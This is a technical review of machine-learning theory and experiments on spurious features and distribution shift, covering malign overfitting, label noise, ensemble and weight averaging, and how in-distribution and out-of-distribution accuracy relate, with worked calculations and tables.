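The max-margin classifier is only one of many interpolating classifiers, but *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no training method can find one that ignores the spurious feature. The title plays on "benign overfitting", the finding that models which fit every training example, including noisy ones, often still predict well on new data of the same kind.

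They consider two training environments with N₁ and N₂ examples, N in total. Given the label, an input has the distribution

x ~ Normal(y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s, σ²I),

where μ_c is the invariant direction and μ_s a perpendicular spurious direction. The number θ sets the strength and sign of the spurious correlation, and equals 1 in the first environment and θ₂ in the second. *Robust error* is the largest error over all θ between −1 and 1. The learner knows which environment each example came from.

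By the theorem, for suitable signal strengths, noise and dimension, the following three results each hold with probability at least 99 per cent. First, a certain two-stage method achieves a robust error below any chosen target. Second, interpolating classifiers are easy to find, and the average of label times input is an example. Third, any classifier that is computed from the data and separates the training set by more than a chosen margin has a robust error of at least one half, which is no better than guessing.

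This happens even though the ideal classifier, with weights μ_c, itself interpolates the data. The obstacle is that the learner can't recognise it. Wald and colleagues draw the directions μ_c and μ_s at random in a space of very high dimension. Any part of the weight vector outside the span of the training examples then has almost no overlap with either direction, so only combinations of the training examples matter. To separate the data by the required margin, such a combination must put a certain minimum weight on the first environment's examples, which brings in the spurious direction. The ratio of the weights' overlap with μ_s to their overlap with μ_c is at least about

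(‖μ_s‖²/‖μ_c‖²) · N₁γ/√N₂,

where γ is the required margin, measured relative to the typical length of an input. If the ratio is 1 or more, some θ between −1 and 0 makes the two overlaps cancel, and the classifier is then reduced to chance.

γ can be as small as one likes, provided it is above zero and the spurious signal is strong enough. The theorem is therefore more general than the one by Sagawa and colleagues, which concerns only the max-margin classifier. It does restrict θ₂, however. With environments of equal size and the largest margin the theorem allows, θ₂ must be above about −0.01. For the result to cover every θ₂ at that margin, the second environment must be roughly 4,600 times smaller than the first (own calculation). Two environments with strongly opposed correlations are outside its scope unless one of them is tiny.

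The two-stage method avoids the problem by imposing invariance on a model too small to interpolate. It sets aside half of each environment's data and computes the average of label times input separately for each environment from the other half. This gives two classifiers, w₁ and w₂, each of which may interpolate its own data. In the second stage the method combines them as v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ and chooses v₁ and v₂ on the data it set aside, subject to the condition that positive examples have the same average score in both environments. With unlimited data this condition becomes

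v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0,

and the spurious direction cancels. If θ₂ is 0, for example, the condition sets v₁ to zero and the method uses only the environment without a spurious correlation. The method needs θ₁ and θ₂ to differ noticeably (the simplified statement assumes a gap of more than 0.1), since otherwise nothing in the data reveals which direction is spurious.

Wald and colleagues simulated this model with θ₂ = 0, using 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second. Five methods that use environment or group information, including IRM and GroupDRO, improved on ERM in low dimensions. Once they began to interpolate, at about 100 dimensions, their robust accuracy approached that of ERM. The two-stage method never interpolated, and it learned robust classifiers as the dimension grew.

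On Waterbirds they instead measured the difference in false negative rates between birds on land and birds on water. As in the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, the model was linear on random features of a pretrained network. In ordinary training, a penalty on this difference worked until the model interpolated, at about 1,000 features, and was ineffective beyond that. With the two-stage method, which here reused the training data in the second stage instead of setting some aside, the same penalty reduced the difference by 20 per cent on average, at every model size. The experiment confirms that interpolation disables the penalty in ordinary training, but the reduction is too small to show that the two-stage method is a good remedy in practice.

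### Label noise and the spurious feature together

Label noise forces an interpolating model to memorise more examples, and Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, examine how this combines with a spurious correlation. They assume that the invariant features separate the true classes perfectly and then flip a share η of the labels. Let w_inv be the weights on the invariant features in the best classifier that uses only those features and noise coordinates, and w_spu the corresponding weights for the spurious features. Their theorem states that the spurious classifier has the smaller total norm, with high probability, if

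‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n · λ · (1 − 2η) · C,

where C is the average cost of memorising one example. With C = 4/(σ²d), the right-hand side is exactly the difference between the two memorisation costs in the worked example. Label noise and a small minority share both lower this threshold, and more training data raises it.

The theorem treats the left-hand side as given. In the worked example, the best weights shrink as label noise increases, which completely offsets the lower threshold. Simulations by Qiao and Low, however, showed a reversal. They used 3,000 noise coordinates and 1,000 examples, of which about 1 per cent were minority examples. The invariant classifier had the smaller norm when labels were clean, but the spurious one tended to have the smaller norm as label noise increased. With only three times as many noise coordinates as examples, the noise vectors are far from perpendicular,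 so the exact cancellation need not occur. Whether label noise shifts a model towards the spurious feature therefore depends on details of the data that the theorem does not address.

Label noise can harm the minority even without such a shift, because a classifier that memorises many examples also has a large random component in its score on new inputs. In the worked example, with both features in use, 10 per cent label noise increases the squared norm of the memorising weights about eightfold. Accuracy on new minority examples falls from roughly 90 to roughly 65 per cent, while accuracy on majority examples stays close to 100 per cent (own calculation, with σ = 0.1). The randomness causes more errors in the minority because its margin is almost zero, while the majority's is large. This matches the main result of the simulations by Qiao and Low, in which ERM classified new minority examples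 almost perfectly with clean labels, but label noise raised the minority error much more than the majority error. Collecting more data reduced both errors.

Some training methods make memorisation harder. For a single example with label +1, the IRM penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient by a factor that, if the penalty is strong, is negative for scores from just above 0 to about 1.3 (own calculation). Training therefore pushes the score back down before the model can fit the example confidently. V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, has a similar effect. GroupDRO has no such penalty, but it slows memorisation for a while by concentrating training on the worst group.

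Qiao and Low tested this on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 85 per cent of training images but only 10 per cent of test images. ERM was competitive when there was little label noise, but IRM and V-REx did clearly better as the noise increased. With 25 per cent label noise and four times the usual training time, ERM and GroupDRO memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx largely did not. In the simulation by Wald and colleagues, IRM ended up no better than ERM, but there it interpolated, which it did not do on ColoredMNIST. Both results are consistent with the view that these penalties help only while they prevent interpolation.

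The advantage did not carry over to real images. Qiao and Low fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, using the four groups as environments. They also made harder versions, Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, each with two environments that contain a mixture of groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | ERM, original labels | ERM, 10% noise | GroupDRO, 10% noise | IRM, 10% noise | V-REx, 10% noise |
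|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| CelebA | 88.1 | 63.1 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 | 65.4 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 69.9 |

Making 10 per cent of the labels wrong lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy by 6 to 25 points. V-REx was the best method on the two harder versions, by 1 point on Waterbirds+ and 4.5 on CelebA+, but it was worse than ERM on the other two, and IRM was worse than ERM on all four. ERM has an unusual advantage in the first and third rows, because it gives each environment equal weight and the environments are the groups. On four other data sets, whose test images come from a new kind of source, Mixup (which trains on blends of two images) did best, with ERM close behind.

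Qiao and Low suggest several reasons for the difference from ColoredMNIST. Pretrained networks need few training steps, which leaves little time for memorising. The spurious feature may also not be the easier one to learn. In CelebA, a person's gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair. Methods that compare environments also need the spurious correlation to vary between them. It differs by 10 percentage points between the two training environments of ColoredMNIST, but by less than 2 in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+.

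## Many spurious features: shift probability and model averaging

The models so far have a single spurious feature or a single spurious direction. A photograph of a cow contains many spurious features, such as the grass, a fence and the light, and they need not all be misleading at once. When one strong spurious feature outweighs the invariant one, OOD accuracy falls to the rate at which that feature still matches the label. With several, OOD accuracy also depends on whether the broken features point to the same wrong class. Lin and colleagues analysed this case in 2023 and used it to explain why averaging trained models often improves OOD accuracy.

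### Counting votes

In their model of cows, camels and dogs, a network uses n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, all of strength 1, in perpendicular directions and with the same small noise. Because all the features match the class in training, a network trained on unlimited data gives them equal weight. Apart from noise, each class's score is then the number of features that point to it, and the network predicts by majority vote.

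At test time, the invariant features still indicate the true class. Under the random redrawing described earlier, with shift probability p, each spurious feature indicates the true class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and each wrong class with probability p/3. Each draw applies to a whole class in a given test environment (for example, all the dogs there stand on grass), and OOD accuracy is averaged over environments.

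Suppose a network uses two invariant and three spurious features. It is wrong if all three spurious features vote for the same wrong class, which wins by three votes to two. This has probability 2 · (p/3)³ = 2p³/27. If two of them vote for one wrong class and one for the other, the true class ties with a wrong one at two votes each, which has probability 6 · (p/3)³ = 2p³/9. In all other cases the network is right. Noise decides a tie, so half of the ties are errors, and

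accuracy of one network = 1 − 2p³/27 − ½ · 2p³/9 = 1 − 5p³/27.

Now average the outputs of two such networks that have no features in common. The true class has four certain votes, and there are six spurious features. An outright error needs all six on one wrong class, or five on one and the sixth on the other, with total probability 14p⁶/729. Ties occur when five vote for a wrong class and one for the true class, or when the wrong classes split the six votes four to two. Their probability is 4p⁵/81 + 2p⁶/243. Counting half of the ties as errors gives

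accuracy of the average = 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729.

Lin and colleagues state this formula for the average. For the single network, however, they state 1 − p³/9, which subtracts only the ties and not the outright errors. The proof in their appendix gives 1 − 5p³/27. At p = 0.9, the corrected formula gives the single network an accuracy of 86.5 per cent instead of 91.9, while the average of two networks has 97.3 per cent. Their simulations gave 86.6 and 97.4 per cent, which agrees with the proof. The mistake understates the gain from averaging, which is 10.8 points here, not 5.4.

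### The number of spurious features

With many features, a normal approximation can replace the counting. The true class's lead over a particular wrong class is n_v plus one contribution from each spurious feature, which is +1, −1 or 0. A contribution has mean 1 − p and variance p(5 − 3p)/3. The lead therefore has mean (1 − p)n_s + n_v, and its standard deviation grows like √n_s. Dividing the first by √n_s gives the general formula:

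OOD accuracy = F_p( ((1 − p)n_s + n_v) / √n_s ).

Here F_p(t) is the probability that the true class leads both wrong classes. It equals the probability that two normal variables with mean t, variance p(5 − 3p)/3 and covariance p(4 − 3p)/3 are both positive. F_p increases with t.

For a single model with a fixed number of invariant features, the argument is (1 − p)√n_s + n_v/√n_s. The first term grows with n_s and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest at (own calculation)

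n_s = n_v / (1 − p).

Adding spurious features therefore lowers accuracy at first and raises it later. When there are few, each new one adds randomness that can outvote the invariant features. When there are many, their combined vote is reliable, because for any p below 1 each spurious feature still votes for the true class more often than for either wrong one. The table shows OOD accuracy for p = 0.9 and five invariant features, which is lowest with 50 spurious features (own calculation).

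| Spurious features n_s | Argument of F_p | Accuracy by the formula | Accuracy by counting votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.46 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| 20 | 1.57 | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| 50 | 1.41 | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| 100 | 1.50 | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| 200 | 1.77 | 97.0% | 96.9% |

The formula slightly overestimates accuracy when there are few features. For the network with two invariant and three spurious features, it gives 90.6 per cent, four percentage points above the exact count.

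The depth of the dip depends strongly on the shift probability p. At p = 0.7 the minimum moves to about 17 spurious features, where accuracy is still above 99 per cent. At p = 1 the spurious votes are pure noise, and every additional spurious feature lowers accuracy.

Lin and colleagues assume that the noise is small, so a model that used only the invariant features would be almost perfect at any p. Spurious features can therefore never improve accuracy in their setup. If there are fewer spurious features than invariant ones, they can't outweigh the invariant features, so they do no harm. Otherwise they are malign for every p above zero, and the recovery at large n_s only undoes harm they caused.

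### Why averaging helps

Lin and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a dog that has brown fur and stands on grass. In the training data, grass was correlated with cows and brown fur with camels. One network relies on the animal's shape and the background, and gives the classes dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Another relies on shape and fur, and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both networks are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly favor dog. Averaging preserves the dog score because both networks use shape, and halves the incorrect scores because they fall on different classes.

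In the general formula, averaging the outputs of two networks with equal feature counts and no spurious features in common doubles the numerator and multiplies the denominator by √2, so the argument of F_p grows by a factor of √2. This holds even if both networks use the same invariant features, because each of those then counts twice.

The more diverse set of spurious features, to which Lin and colleagues attribute the gain, is only part of the explanation. Suppose two networks share five invariant features and have 20 different spurious features each, with p = 0.9. By the formula, each alone has an accuracy of 94.8 per cent and their average has 99.3 per cent. A single network trained on the five invariant features and all 40 spurious ones has the same diversity, but its accuracy is 92.5 per cent (own calculation). Averaging works because the second network adds votes for the true class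 as well as new spurious features.

For averaging to help, the second network must therefore have learned something invariant. Lin and colleagues point out that the average can be worse than the better network if the other is much weaker. Averaging with a network that has 20 spurious features and no invariant ones lowers accuracy from 94.8 to 92.5 per cent. According to the formula, one invariant feature is enough for the average to match the better network (own calculation).

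Averaging a model with a much less accurate one can still raise accuracy. In another of their examples, a pretrained model uses two invariant and four spurious features, and a fine-tuned version of it uses one invariant and six spurious features. At p = 0.9, counting votes gives an accuracy of 84.3 per cent for the pretrained model, 65.0 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 87.7 per cent for their average (own calculation).

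### Averaging weights instead of outputs

One can average the weights of two networks and run the single resulting network, instead of running both and averaging their outputs. This usually requires that both started from the same pretrained model, since averaging the weights of networks trained from different random starts often gives accuracy close to chance. In earlier experiments on shifted data, averaging weights did better than averaging outputs, and Lin and colleagues offer an explanation.

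In their model, a network has a selector, which adds up the features it uses, and a classifier, which scores the sum. Averaging the weights averages both parts, so a feature that both networks use counts twice in the combined selector and twice in the combined classifier. This gives it four times the influence of a feature that only one network uses, whereas averaging the outputs gives it only twice the influence. Averaging weights is therefore better if the networks share many invariant features and few spurious ones. A similar product appears in a two-layer ReLU network close to its pretrained weights, where the two methods differ only in the term that multiplies the changes in the two layers.

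Their small example has two networks, each with two invariant and three spurious features, that share one of each kind. The proposition in the paper assigns the two accuracy formulas to the wrong methods. The proof, which a separate count of the votes confirms, gives

averaged weights: 1 − 4p⁴/81 − 8p⁵/243, averaged outputs: 1 − 4p⁴/81 − p⁵/27.

At p = 0.9 these are 94.8 and 94.6 per cent, so the advantage is tiny. It is larger in a simulation where each network has five invariant and 20 spurious features, and the two networks share four of the invariant features and one of the spurious ones. Averaging the weights gave an accuracy of 99.9 per cent there, and averaging the outputs gave 98.9 per cent.

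Lin and colleagues also claim more generally that averaging weights is better when ρ_v/ρ_s is above 3(1 − p)n_s/n_v, where ρ_v and ρ_s are the fractions of invariant and spurious features that the networks share. This does not follow from their accuracy formulas, which give a threshold of about 3 + 2(1 − p)n_s/n_v for small overlaps (own calculation). With five invariant features, 20 spurious features and p = 0.9, the threshold is 3.8 instead of 1.2, so the networks would have to share a much larger fraction of their invariant features than of their spurious ones.

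They conjecture that this is common, because there are few invariant features to learn and fine-tuned models always learn some of them, but they acknowledge that they have no proof, and their evidence is indirect. They combined CLIP, which can classify images without further training, with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. On variants of ImageNet, where both models should use many of the same invariant features, averaging weights did better than averaging outputs. Averaging weights had no such advantage on four datasets with other classes (scenes, cars, textures and food), where fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught the model few relevant features.

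### An overconfident member

The vote is fair only if the two networks' scores are on a similar scale. Suppose that one of the two networks in the first example is overconfident and multiplies all its scores by more than five. Its own predictions don't change, but in the average it outvotes its partner whenever it has a preference, and the partner only breaks its ties. Accuracy becomes

1 − 2p³/27 − 5p⁶/243,

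which is 93.5 per cent at p = 0.9. This is better than either network alone (86.5) but clearly worse than a balanced average (97.3).

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that rebalancing did not help language-model ensembles out of distribution, though their members may well have been differently calibrated. It tested several schemes that weighted the members token by token, for example by the entropy of their predictions, and none did better than equal weights. The two results are compatible because these ensembles averaged probabilities. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an overconfident member is less able to dominate than when raw scores or weights are averaged (own reasoning).

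### Thirty-two coloured patches

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, in which each image contains a handwritten digit and 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch matches the digit's class perfectly. At test time, each patch is independently recoloured at random from the ten colours with probability p. In a control, SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches have the same colour, so they act as one spurious feature. The networks had two layers with 64 hidden units. The researchers averaged only outputs because they had no suitable pretrained model for averaging weights. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent.

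| Shift probability p | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 separate patches, one network | 71.1 | 60.1 | 48.6 | 36.9 | 26.0 |
| 32 separate patches, two networks | 78.6 | 67.6 | 55.3 | 42.3 | 29.3 |
| 32 separate patches, 16 networks | 86.8 | 77.3 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| one shared colour, one network | 37.4 | 32.6 | 27.9 | 23.3 | 19.3 |
| one shared colour, 16 networks | 37.4 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 23.2 | 19.2 |

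When the patches vary separately, averaging two networks adds 3 to 8 points, and averaging 16 adds more. Researchers blacked out individual patches and found that each network depended on a different subset, while the average used more of them. When the patches all share one colour, the networks all rely on the same feature, and averaging makes no difference.

The single-colour accuracies are almost exactly 1 − 0.9p, the rate at which the colour still matches the digit (own calculation), so these networks evidently ignored the digit's shape. The networks with separate patches also made poor use of them. At p = 0.7, a simple vote over all 32 patches would be right nearly every time (own calculation), but even 16 networks together reached only 87 per cent.

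MNIST networks without such patches classify about 98 per cent of digits correctly, as in the experiments on rare patterns described earlier. Compared with that, the colours are malign over the whole range in the table, with or without averaging, but not at smaller shifts. With separate patches, a single network had an accuracy of 99.2 per cent at p = 0.4 and 95.8 per cent at p = 0.5. Averaging two networks gave 99.8 and 98.1 per cent. The break-even shift probability is therefore between 0.4 and 0.5 for one network and about 0.5 for two. With one shared colour it would be only about 0.02 (own calculation). In this data set, the number of independent spurious features affects the break-even point far more than averaging does.

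Independence is therefore the crucial assumption. If all the spurious features in the three-class model shifted together to the same wrong class, a network with more spurious than invariant features would be wrong with probability 2p/3. At p = 0.9, both the network and the averaged model would have an accuracy of 40 per cent (own calculation). In photographs, spurious features probably shift neither fully independently nor all together. Moving a cow from a meadow to a beach changes the ground, the horizon and the light at once, but not the cow's fur.

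### Averaging on real images

For natural images, Lin and colleagues studied WiSE-FT, a 2022 method by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues that averages the weights of a pretrained model with those of the same model after fine-tuning. They applied it to CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested the averaged model on five variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an older network had misclassified.

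On a substantial share of the shifted images, the averaged model was right although both of its parents were wrong, as the brown dog example predicts. Both parents were right and the average wrong on only about 0.5 per cent of images in each data set. These results do not show which features caused the errors. The only direct evidence that the parents relied on different features is heat maps of the image regions that each model used.

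The theory also predicts that an overconfident parent model weakens the average. The fine-tuned model was highly overconfident, with an average confidence above 70 per cent on ImageNet-A but an accuracy of only 37 per cent. Lin and colleagues therefore fine-tuned CLIP with Mixup and label smoothing, which both reduce overconfidence. Label smoothing does this by moving part of each label's weight to the other classes. They then averaged the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one and called the method BANG. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

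| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Mean of the five variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 68.3 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned, Mixup and label smoothing | 82.9 | 65.8 | 43.6 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| BANG, Mixup and label smoothing | 81.6 | 79.7 | 58.2 | 64.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 4 points on the variants. Averaging the weights kept the ImageNet gain and raised accuracy on the variants to about 5 points above the pretrained model's.

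BANG adds another 1.9 points, but it is less clear that better-balanced confidence is the reason, because the two techniques also improve the fine-tuned model. To separate the effects, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and gave it less weight in the average, which raised the mean from 63.0 to 64.1 per cent. Reducing its weight only in the last layer had no effect. The 1.1-point gain supports their account, but some of it could have come from choosing the best weight separately for each test set, or from moving the average towards the other model, which does better on shifted data.

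A rival explanation for the success of weight averaging is that it moves a model towards flatter regions of the loss surface, where a small difference between the training loss and the test loss does less damage. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes this as a common intuition and adds that averaging works especially well when the models lie in the same basin of low loss. Lin and colleagues object that analyses based on flat minima fail to explain many experimental results. Their own theory takes the features each network has learned as given and does not address basins.

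Both explanations could be right, and experiments with deliberately different models do not distinguish between them. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) reports an experiment in which each network was trained on CIFAR-10 with some classes left out. A method that moves a model's weights step by step towards those of the trained networks significantly improved OOD performance. Networks that have seen different classes have probably learned different features, which fits the account by Lin and colleagues. But each may also have learned invariant features that the others lack, and in the three-class model those extra votes raise accuracy too.

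## When in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together and when they diverge

Across many models, those with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and practitioners rely on this when they pick the model with the best validation score. However, fine-tuning CLIP raised its accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on the shifted variants. The two-feature Gaussian model can produce either pattern, depending on how the models being compared differ.

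Let both features have unit noise, and give a classifier the weight cos θ on the invariant feature and sin θ on the spurious one. At θ = 0 it ignores the background, and it relies on the background more as θ grows. By the accuracy formula derived earlier,

ID = Φ(s_v cos θ + s_s sin θ),

OOD = (1 − p) · Φ(s_v cos θ + s_s sin θ) + p · Φ(s_v cos θ − s_s sin θ),

where p is again the shift probability. The table shows the case s_v = s_s = 1 (own calculation).

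| θ | ID accuracy | Accuracy on reversed examples | OOD accuracy, p = 0.1 | OOD accuracy, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 15° | 89.0% | 76.0% | 87.7% | 82.5% |
| 30° | 91.4% | 64.3% | 88.7% | 77.8% |
| 45° | 92.1% | 50.0% | 87.9% | 71.1% |
| 60° | 91.4% | 35.7% | 85.8% | 63.6% |

When the models differ only in θ and p = 0.5, each increase in θ from 0° to 45° raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. With p = 0.1, both rise until θ is about 30°, after which OOD accuracy falls while ID accuracy continues to rise slowly.

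ID accuracy is highest at 45°, so it hardly changes near that angle. Models at 35° and 55° both have an ID accuracy of 91.8 per cent, but with p = 0.5 their OOD accuracies are 75.8 and 66.1 per cent. Someone who compared only the models with the best ID accuracy would find no relation between the two accuracies.

Now suppose the models share the same θ but differ in how clearly they pick up both features. With θ = 30° and p = 0.5, doubling both signal-to-noise ratios from 1 to 2 raises ID accuracy from 91.4 to 99.7 per cent and OOD accuracy from 77.8 to 88.2 per cent. Both rise because the invariant feature contributes more to the score than the spurious one. When the spurious feature dominates, clearer features make the classifier more consistently wrong on reversed examples. With ERM's weights and p = 0.5, increasing s_v from 0.5 to 1 and s_s from 1 to 2 raises ID accuracy from 86.8 to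 98.7 per cent but lowers OOD accuracy from 56.0 to 53.9 per cent.

### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence for a positive relation comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern image networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. Both accuracies were first transformed with Φ⁻¹, the *probit* function, which turns 84.1 per cent into 1 and 97.7 per cent into 2. The models lay close to a straight line, usually below the diagonal. A linear fit explained 99.7 per cent of the variance for CIFAR-10 and a newly collected copy of its test set (1,060 models), 99.6 per cent for ImageNet and its copy, and 98.4 per cent for satellite images from later years. Changing the hyperparameters, the training time or the amount of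 training data moved a model only along the line.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a Gaussian model in d dimensions. In training, an input is normally distributed around y·μ with noise level σ in every direction. At test time the mean becomes αμ + βΔ and the noise level becomes γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. For a linear classifier with weights w,

Φ⁻¹(OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (w·Δ)/‖w‖.

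The first term is a straight line through the origin with slope α/γ. The second is a deviation from that line. This deviation is small in high dimensions because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed weight vector. The theorem bounds it by (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d) with probability at least 1 − δ. With the simulation's values of α = 0.7, γ = 1 and d = 100,000, a classifier with 95 per cent ID accuracy should have about 87.5 per cent OOD accuracy (own calculation).

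A reversing background violates the assumption that Δ is random. In the two-feature model, the shift lies entirely along the spurious direction, where the classifier has a positive weight because the spurious feature predicted the label in training. The factor (w·Δ)/‖w‖ is then −sin θ, which does not shrink as d grows. Miller and colleagues point out that the linear relationship can also fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A spurious correlation can make it fail without an adversary, because the training data already determine which direction will be harmful.

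They also found cases where the relationship is not linear. When they added random noise of equal variance to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, a linear fit explained only 44 per cent of the variance, compared with 93 per cent when the noise had the same covariance as the images. This agrees with an extension of their model, in which the relationship stays linear if the shift multiplies the whole covariance by a constant, but not if it adds equal noise in every direction.

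In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images and are tested on images from a new hospital. Their ID and OOD accuracies did not fall on a line, and models with 95 per cent ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50 to 95 per cent. On some data sets, pretraining changed the relationship between the two accuracies. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, perhaps because they had learned from ImageNet to ignore the viewpoint.

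### Inverse relations and the selection of models

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also uses Camelyon17 as its main example. Earlier studies that plotted out-of-distribution against in-distribution accuracy had found rising lines, vertical lines and shapeless clouds, but almost never a falling line. One explanation was that real shifts are too mild to produce one. Teney and colleagues argue that those studies looked at too narrow a selection of models.

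They started from ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. For each, they froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ordinary ERM models. They then repeated the retraining with a penalty that pushes 24 copies of the last layer to depend on different features. The penalty is the sum of the dot products between the copies' input gradients, so it is low when each copy is sensitive to a different direction. This gave another 24,000 models with a much wider spread of accuracies.

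Within a single pretrained network, training the last layer for longer tended to raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The effect is small in the ERM models, visible only when zoomed in to a range of a few points. It is clear in the diverse models, whose OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy up to a peak and then falls, as in the p = 0.1 column of the table above.

To show how an earlier study could have missed the trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, Teney and colleagues plotted all ten pretrained networks together, keeping only the ERM models trained for ten epochs. The points formed a vertical line, the pattern Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2022. Pooling the networks hides the trade-off because their overall OOD accuracy differs, and fixing the number of epochs removes the models in which it appears.

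They tested five more data sets, without the diversity penalty, and found an inverse relation in four. On WildTime-arXiv, where a language model assigns paper abstracts to 172 categories and the test papers come from a different period, the trade-off appeared both between training methods and between epochs of the same run. It also appeared on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy as the OOD measure. On CivilComments, it was pronounced when they fine-tuned the whole network but minimal when they trained only the last layer. On yearbook portraits, the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models. On hospital readmission records, the fifth data set, the relation was mostly positive throughout.

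The criticism of biased model selection is convincing for Camelyon17, where the plot shows a vertical or a falling pattern depending on which of the trained models are included. But it does not show that inverse relations are common. Teney and colleagues say that their frequency is hard to estimate, and Miller and colleagues varied training time and hyperparameters on several data sets and found that the accuracies stayed on the line. The two sets of results are compatible if the shifts in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet copies barely affect any feature that the models use.

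Teney and colleagues give a theorem in which adding one spurious feature to a linear regression lowers the ID loss and raises the OOD loss. The spurious feature equals the label plus noise in both environments, and only the amount of noise changes, so the correlation never changes sign. Likewise, the two-feature classifier with s_v = s_s = 1 and equal weights does worse than the invariant feature alone once the noise on the background is more than √3 (about 1.7) times its training level (own calculation).

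### Label noise and many irrelevant features

A spurious correlation alone may not be enough to make the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) combine it with label noise and *nuisance features*, which are inputs unrelated to the label. An interpolating model memorises its mislabelled examples in the weights on these inputs. The weights do little harm on in-distribution test data, because the inputs vary randomly and their effects largely cancel. If a distribution shift moves many of the inputs in an unfavourable direction, the effects add up.

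The theorem concerns a linear classifier on inputs whose signal coordinates determine the true label perfectly. The shift adds a random vector to the nuisance coordinates and leaves the signal alone. Let m be the number of nuisance coordinates on which the classifier has a weight. The theorem has three conditions:

- The size of every one of these m weights lies between τ and M.
- The average shift opposes the weights. If the shift in coordinate i has mean νᵢ, the sum of −wᵢνᵢ over the m coordinates must be at least γ times the sum of |wᵢ|, for some γ above zero.
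- The margins are small, in that no input classified as positive has a score S above mτγ.

Then the shift turns any such input negative with probability at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

Γ = (mτγ − S)² / (2σ²mM²)

and σ measures the spread of the shift around its mean. The argument is that the shift lowers the score by at least mτγ on average, while the random part of the change grows only like √m. With enough nuisance weights the drop is almost certain to exceed the margin. A corollary relaxes the third condition, so that the error depends on the fraction of inputs with small margins.

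A separate result by Sanyal and colleagues connects the first condition to label noise. They prove a lower bound on the largest nuisance weight in the smallest-norm linear model that fits noisy labels exactly, and the bound is much weaker when the labels are clean. Because the first condition requires a lower bound on all the nuisance weights, not just the largest, the link between label noise and the theorem rests partly on simulations.

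### Why more data made matters worse

In those simulations, each input had one signal coordinate and 299 nuisance coordinates, and 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong. Sanyal and colleagues trained a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and measured ID accuracy on correctly labelled data. As they added training examples, ID accuracy rose in every case, while OOD accuracy rose with clean labels and fell with noisy ones. The nuisance weights increased in number and average size as the data set grew, and did so faster with more label noise.

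A larger sample contains more wrong labels even if their share stays the same, and the model stores each one. Take again the worked example from the section on interpolation, with 100,000 noise coordinates of noise level σ = 0.1 and wrong labels in a share η = 0.1 of n examples. Let the classifier use the invariant feature with a margin of 1 and memorise only the mislabelled examples. If the test data shift each noise coordinate by a small amount ν against the sign of its weight, the score falls by about (own calculation)

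ν · √(8ηn/π) / σ.

With ν = 0.003, which is 3 per cent of the noise level, the drop is 0.68 for 2,000 examples, 0.96 for 4,000 and 1.35 for 8,000, growing with the square root of the number of wrong labels. Accuracy on positive examples falls from above 99.9 per cent to 63 per cent and then 2 per cent, while ID accuracy stays near 100 per cent.

The example depends on a shift directed against the weights. If each coordinate instead moved by 0.003 in a random direction, the score for 4,000 examples would typically change by about 0.004, roughly 250 times less. This is the random shift of Miller and colleagues, and it does not harm the classifier.

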